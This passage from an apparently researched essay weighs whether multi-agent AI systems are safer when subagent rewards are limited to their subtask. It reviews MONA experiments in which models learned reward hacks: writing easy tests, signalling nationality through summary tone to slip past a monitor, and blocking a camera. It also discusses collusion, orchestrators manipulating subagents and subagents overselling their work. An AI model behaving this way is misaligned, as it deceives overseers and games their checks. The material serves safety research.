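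### OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek

The largest known swarm worked on the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that OpenAI's agents resolved in 2026. Jha and colleagues put the total at tens of thousands of agents. According to *Avalon-M1*, the group that produced the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, and agents could message others in their group. OpenAI's researchers chose which version of the problem each group worked on, moved agents between problems and passed ideas between groups.

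People therefore did some of the work that a trained orchestrator would do. OpenAI did not try the problem with a single agent, so the result doesn't show how much the swarm helped. It also doesn't show whether the agents had learned to cooperate through reinforcement learning or were following instructions. For deployment, OpenAI's product documentation, as *Avalon-M1* summarises it, advises developers to use subagents for independent work and to avoid them when many agents would have to edit the same material.

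Anthropic's account of its Research feature likewise focuses on system and prompt design. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also summarised in *Avalon-M1*, adds tests of teams with up to 100 agents on 24-hour tasks. Scores rose with team size, but the gains diminished. On one set of tasks that involved writing proofs for the Lean proof checker, a team of 100 agents with only messaging tools split into two tiers, with about a dozen acting as sub-leads. The same model did not form a hierarchy on a knowledge-base task.

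This hierarchy developed during a single run, while the model's weights stayed fixed. It shows that a finished model can organise a team, but not whether Anthropic rewarded it for doing so in training. Avalon-M1's leads are better evidence that training had an effect, because they became more common as the weights changed.

DeepSeek appears to have trained delegation more directly. *Avalon-M1* describes the reward for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the team's outcome plus a collaboration bonus minus a latency penalty. Unlike Avalon-M1's deadline, a latency penalty can favour the faster of two equally successful rollouts. The collaboration bonus could encourage needless messages or subagents, depending on how DeepSeek measures collaboration. The description does not specify which instances DeepSeek updated.

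### Training methods and team sizes compared

In the table, "not established" means that the evidence above does not settle the point, not that the developer has kept the information secret.

| System | Roles updated | Reward | Shared weights | Team size in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avalon-M1 | CEO and specialists | One collective reward, with penalties for tool errors and unfilled places | Yes | Up to 9 agents |
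| Kimi K2.5 | Orchestrator only | Task outcome, plus temporary bonuses for creating subagents and finishing subtasks | No, subagents used frozen checkpoints in training | Up to 100 subagents |
| Kimi K2.6, K3 and K3.1 Pro | Not established | Not established | Not established | Up to 300 subagents in K2.6, more than 20 in a K3 example |
| MiniMax M4 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
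| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Not established | Team outcome, collaboration bonus and latency penalty | Not established | Not established |
| OpenAI's Navier-Stokes agents | Not established | Not established | Not established | About 10,000 agents at once in one group |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Up to 100 agents in tests |

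## Whether to limit subagent rewards to the subtask for safety

Moonshot froze the subagents in *Kimi K2.5* for practical reasons, but what a developer trains subagents on also affects safety. A developer who wants subagents to keep improving could limit their rewards to the subtask instead of freezing the subagents. A grader would score each subagent based on its assignment, actions and report, and would finalize the score before any other instance used the report. Training on the subagent's text would use only that score. The grader could judge how useful the report looks for the wider task, but could not observe or simulate what happens after the subagent submits it. The orchestrator would still train on the final outcome.

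Many existing role-specific rewards are not limited to the subtask. M-GRPO adds a term for the final answer to the subagent's reward, and MALT and Optimas derive their scores from final answers. MarsRL's verifier reward is limited to the subtask, since it depends only on whether the verdict is right.

### Why the restriction might make a system safer

Suppose an orchestrator asks one subagent to write a program and another to write its tests, and the final score is the share of tests passed. A shared outcome reward favours easy tests because they raise everyone's score. If a grader scores the tests before the program exists, the tester's reward doesn't depend on whether the program later passes them. More generally, this kind of grading stops training from favouring subagents that steer later instances.

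Farquhar and colleagues call the easy-test strategy "multi-step reward hacking", in which the high reward requires at least two steps. Limiting a subagent's reward to its subtask targets hacks of this kind that span several instances, but it does not address single-step hacks, such as flattering the grader in a report.

Limiting a subagent's reward to its subtask also gives the grader less to check. Examining ten tests or one search log is easier than examining a rollout with dozens of instances, and a hack confined to one subtask should show up in one log.

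### The evidence from MONA

The nearest experiments test Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a method that Farquhar and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind. It trains each step only on

reward for a step = immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much a step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training never credits a step with later rewards, but it can still reinforce a step that helps later if the overseer can see why it should help.

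Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards. But it still has an incentive to influence the approval it receives now, for example by misleading the overseer.

Their first test resembles the example above, except that one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, did both jobs. It wrote ten tests and then a program. Another model graded the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much they covered, and the program's score depended on how many of those tests it passed. The test grade had a tenth of the weight of the program's score. These invented scores show how the two methods differ:

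| Tests | Test grade | Program score | Ordinary total | MONA reward for the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Easy | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.08 | 0.08 |

The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did learn to write easy tests. It earned more measured reward than the model trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The pattern held across ten training runs per method. The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often such hacking would arise in practice.

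MONA's success here also depended on the grader. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Lindner, one of the method's developers, thought the grader probably gave higher scores to more comprehensive tests, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. If it had scored thorough and less thorough tests equally, MONA would have given the model no reason to prefer the thorough ones.

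The second test is closer to a subagent reporting to an orchestrator. The model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The data were biased so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to signal an applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary. For a Welsh applicant whose expenses nearly equalled her income, the model described her finances favourably. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it wrote that she had little money to spare. The monitor rarely flagged a problem. Under MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

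In a variation on this experiment, the researchers let a frozen decision maker act on the summary and used the result as approval, instead of asking a model to rate the summary. The hidden signal came back, although training was still myopic. A subtask score therefore should not come from running the rest of the task, even with a frozen orchestrator. This rules out using C3's replayed messages to compute subagent rewards under the restriction, however accurately they assign credit.

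The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the attempt when it sees a box go in. By blocking the camera, the agent can push in two boxes and collect twice the reward. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed the original contrast from the released data and then replaced the exact approval with learned classifiers:

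| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The learned-approval run does not show that an imperfect judge is safe. It lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and its agent mostly failed at the task. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Longer training could bring back either competence or hacking.

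### What MONA costs

MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, because it does not optimise total reward. The loss matters when the measured reward is accurate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, a brilliant move that experts at first took for a mistake. An overseer who did not understand why such a move was good would not approve it.

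An agent trained with this method can still outperform its overseer. Assuming perfect optimisation, the agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval for each step equals the expected return from letting that expert take over afterwards. In practice, people can often recognise a good research proposal they would not have thought of, so Lindner expects the method to allow performance well above human level.

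Developers can also lengthen the horizon. When the researchers added noise to the approval in Camera Dropbox, an agent that looked only one step ahead could be incompetent, but one that looked too far ahead learned to hack. Lindner told Filan that horizons of roughly five to 15 steps still gave the intended behaviour. The upper limit depends on how many steps the hack needs. A subagent may influence the orchestrator with one sentence in a report, so even a horizon that includes the orchestrator's next turn could reward the subagent for steering it.

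### When the steps are whole subagents

A subagent's subtask is a much larger step than those MONA tested. Kimi K2.5's subagents could take up to 100 steps each on BrowseComp. If one subagent writes both the tests and the program, it can carry out the easy-test strategy within a single subtask, and a score based on passing those tests would reward it.

Farquhar and colleagues advise choosing the largest step that an overseer can evaluate accurately, provided it is too small for the agent to do anything unacceptably dangerous. In an orchestrator-subagent system, however, the orchestrator decides how large each subtask is. An orchestrator trained on the final score could learn to assign both tests and code to the same subagent because this scores well. The developer would need to limit what a single assignment can contain, or have someone other than the orchestrator write the tests.

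MONA also restricts the reward for every step, whereas this proposal leaves the orchestrator's reward unrestricted. MONA's successful tests involved a single agent coordinating its own actions across steps, not several agents working together.

Farquhar and colleagues tested two agents bidding against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents experimented with this, sometimes by encoding their spending limits in their opening bids, but then settled into the same competitive bidding as agents trained with MONA. The researchers suspect problems with the training set-up, so the result is weak evidence for or against collusion between agents.

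### The orchestrator still has a long horizon

Limiting subagent rewards to the subtask does not remove the incentive for a harmful long-term plan when the orchestrator is trained on the final outcome. The orchestrator can still learn such a plan and divide it into subtasks that look harmless, and each subagent might earn a high subtask score for doing its part well.

The orchestrator may also learn to exploit its subagents. In the loan experiment with a frozen decision maker, the model being trained learned to word summaries so that the decision maker responded to nationality. An orchestrator could learn wording that makes subagents skip a check, whether they are frozen or trained only on their subtasks.

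The best reply is that limiting subagent rewards to the subtask leaves a monitor fewer places to look for long-term plans. The orchestrator must pass its plans to subagents as written instructions, which the monitor can read together. If subagents have no incentive to steer the work themselves, the monitor can concentrate on those instructions. This works less well if the orchestrator learns to write instructions that mean more to a subagent than to a human reader.

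A developer could also train the orchestrator with approval, scoring each delegation before it runs. But Filan noted that an overseer may fail to foresee that another optimiser will act harmfully, even when the overseer correctly predicts that it will achieve its stated goal. Approving a delegation because the subagent will probably complete its assignment would repeat this mistake, so the overseer would also have to judge the subagent's likely method. Training on approval would also lose some of the benefit of training the orchestrator on real outcomes.

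### Shared weights can carry that horizon to subagents

Limiting subagent rewards to the subtask works better if each role has its own weights or adapters, because training the orchestrator also changes any subagents that share its weights. Separating the roles doesn't remove habits that both inherited from earlier training, and it prevents useful skills from transferring between them.

Even with separate weights, a short training horizon does not guarantee a short-sighted model. *Open Problems in Myopia* discusses this for deceptive models, which behave well in training to serve some other goal later. The post warns of several ways a limited horizon can fail to prevent such deception, even though the deception requires giving up reward now for reward later. A subagent that already had such a goal could earn full reward on its subtasks while waiting for a chance to act on it, so limiting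 its reward to the subtask might not remove the goal.

### A judge's approval can bring back long-term aims

The best-known case against this kind of training is AI researcher Richard Ngo's post *Arguments against myopic training* (2020). Ngo's first argument is about performance. With ordinary rewards, a supervisor only has to recognise a good outcome, and the training algorithm identifies which actions led to it. With approval-based rewards, the supervisor has to predict which actions will turn out well, and may need to understand more than the agent does.

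Ngo's second argument is that approval and ordinary rewards can favour exactly the same behaviour. If M(s, a) is the approval for action a in state s, an ordinary agent could instead train on

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × highest approval available in s′

where s′ is the next state. Suppose that γ is 1, the judge gives the thorough report 0.8 and the terse one 0.7, and the best next action after either report earns 0.9. The equivalent rewards are −0.1 and −0.2. Adding the 0.9 still to come gives totals of 0.8 and 0.7, so both kinds of training prefer the thorough report by the same margin. If the judge bases approval on long-term results, a model can therefore benefit from long-term planning under either kind of training.

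Ngo illustrates the danger with a model that writes a novel one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor imagines the rest of the book, which contains propaganda in favour of AI. If this sways the supervisor, the first paragraph gets more approval, and training reinforces the plan to include the propaganda. Ngo argues that a supervisor who cannot predict the book in enough detail to be swayed also cannot predict it well enough to train a very capable author.

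Filan put this argument to Lindner, who agreed that the best policy under MONA could still be a multi-step hack. But Lindner said training is unlikely to reach such a policy, because it improves a model through small changes, and the early steps of a hack usually look odd and earn less approval than ordinary work. This reasoning would not apply to a model that already planned to manipulate its overseer.

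Filan then offered a counterexample in which small changes do lead to the hack. An AI makes slightly intoxicating chemicals, and the overseer approves now because they foresee a pleasant future in which they approve of the result. Lindner accepted that MONA would fail here, because the approval depended on the later reward. They agreed that the danger arises when an overseer can foresee a high score but not what is wrong with how the agent gets it. Lindner thought this was unlikely for a person thinking ahead, but more plausible for a prediction market.

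Another reply is that a small error in an outcome reward can favour an extreme strategy that exploits it over many steps, while a small error in approval usually favours one slightly wrong action. Each further step towards a catastrophe would also need approval. This reply is convincing when the overseer judges actions by recognisable good practice, such as checking two sources. It is much weaker when approval is a forecast of the final score, because the same error then affects every step.

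The disagreement therefore depends on whether a judge can train capable agents without forecasting outcomes in detail. This is easier with subtasks, because a judge can tell, for example, whether a subagent searched the right company filings without predicting the whole report that will use them. But the restriction answers Ngo's performance argument only by leaving the long-range planning to the orchestrator.

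Asking judges for too much foresight is also risky. Carlsmith argues that training a model towards long-term goals makes it more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode, even when the training episodes are short. A judge that rewards a subagent for advancing the whole project could have this effect, though rewarding accuracy and clear statements of uncertainty seems less likely to.

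### Subagents may oversell their work

A subagent whose entire reward comes from a judge can gain by impressing that judge, for example by claiming to have done checks that it never did. Limiting the reward to the subtask also removes the penalty that a shared reward imposes when such a claim leads to a wrong answer, so it could make overselling worse.

The developer can respond by checking the work as well as the report. The subagent's tool log is complete when the subtask ends, so using it does not let later outcomes into the reward. If a false claim adds b to the score, and an audit that happens with probability q always catches it and subtracts L, lying pays on average only when

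b > q × L

If a false claim gains 0.1 in reward and the penalty is 0.5, auditing more than one report in five removes the incentive to make one. Real audits will miss some false claims, so the developer would have to audit more reports or raise the penalty.

A grader can tell from the log whether the subagent opened a filing, but not whether it understood what it read. Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent could explain its action to the overseer before the overseer approves it, but warn that this can make single-step hacking more likely. A grader should therefore give more weight to evidence in the log than to the subagent's own account of how thorough it was.

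### Performance may fall when instances need to help one another

Agents in Jha and colleagues' number-pooling task often stayed silent under individual rewards, but a subtask reward could have given each one credit for sharing its number. A developer can often solve this problem by making help part of the assignment.

This does not cover help that nobody anticipated. A subagent might notice a broken database that another subagent is about to use. If the grader scores only the list of directors, the subagent gets no reward for warning about it. The developer could add a general reward for relevant warnings, but subagents might then produce too many. A shared reward has an advantage here because it can reinforce warnings that turn out to matter, even if nobody listed them in advance.

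Limiting subagent rewards to the subtask does not always reduce performance much, and *Recursive Agent Optimization* even got better results with separate rewards. The restriction should reduce performance only slightly when subtasks are largely independent, and more when success depends on unplanned cooperation.

### Comparing the alternatives

Freezing the subagents does more than a subtask reward to remove the incentive to steer, provided the developer also deploys the frozen checkpoint. But it also limits the subagents' skills and preserves any bad habits they already had.

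Giving subagents separate weights can supplement a reward limited to the subtask but can't replace it. If subagents have their own weights but train on a shared outcome reward, each still has an incentive to influence what happens after its report.

Mixed rewards counteract that incentive only when steering makes the report look worse to the grader. If steering doesn't lower the report's grade, as might be the case with a more persuasive tone, any positive weight on the final outcome encourages steering.

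A developer could instead keep the shared reward and require reports that people can read. This preserves cooperation and may expose crude manipulation, but the loan summaries were readable and still carried a hidden signal. A fixed form listing income, expenses and occupation would have left less room for tone, but also less room for the unexpected caveats that make some reports useful. Farquhar and colleagues advise against training on the full outcome alongside a monitor's score unless the developer can tolerate hidden reasoning.

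| Measure | Incentive for subagents to steer later instances | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask reward, separate weights | None from their own reward | Subagents can mislead the grader |
| Subtask reward, shared weights | Indirect, through orchestrator training | Habits may carry over between roles |
| Frozen subagents, same checkpoint deployed | None from this training | No new skills, and old habits remain |
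| Mixed reward | Direct but weaker | Steering that costs nothing still pays |
| Shared reward, readable reports | Direct | Readable text can hide signals |

### Where the restriction helps most

Limiting a subagent's reward to its subtask should help most when its output affects how the system or its overseers judge later work, such as when it writes tests, labels data, summarises evidence for a decision or reviews another agent's code. In these jobs, a shared reward can favour output that makes the final result look better than it is. The benefit is larger if the final score is unreliable, the grader can check the subtask well and the subagents have separate weights.

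Limiting subagent rewards to the subtask helps less when software can reliably verify the final result. If the system's only output is a mathematical proof, and a proof checker tests it against a statement that the agents cannot change, subagents have little to gain by making a bad result look good. A shared reward could then improve cooperation with little risk, although the developer would still have to control what the agents do while searching for the proof.

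Limiting rewards to the subtask also does little to prevent harm within a single subtask. A subagent that deletes records or disables a permission check to finish its assignment could still earn the full reward. Access limits and penalties for unsafe actions address that risk more directly.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and advised developers to improve monitoring first. Agents have become much more capable since then, which strengthens the case for testing restricted rewards on real delegation. A useful trial would train two versions of the same system, one with shared subagent rewards and one with restricted ones, then compare their task success, hidden signals and false reports. It should test the restriction both when the orchestrator and subagents share weights and when they don't, because a restriction that works only with separate weights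 would require many developers to change how they build these systems.
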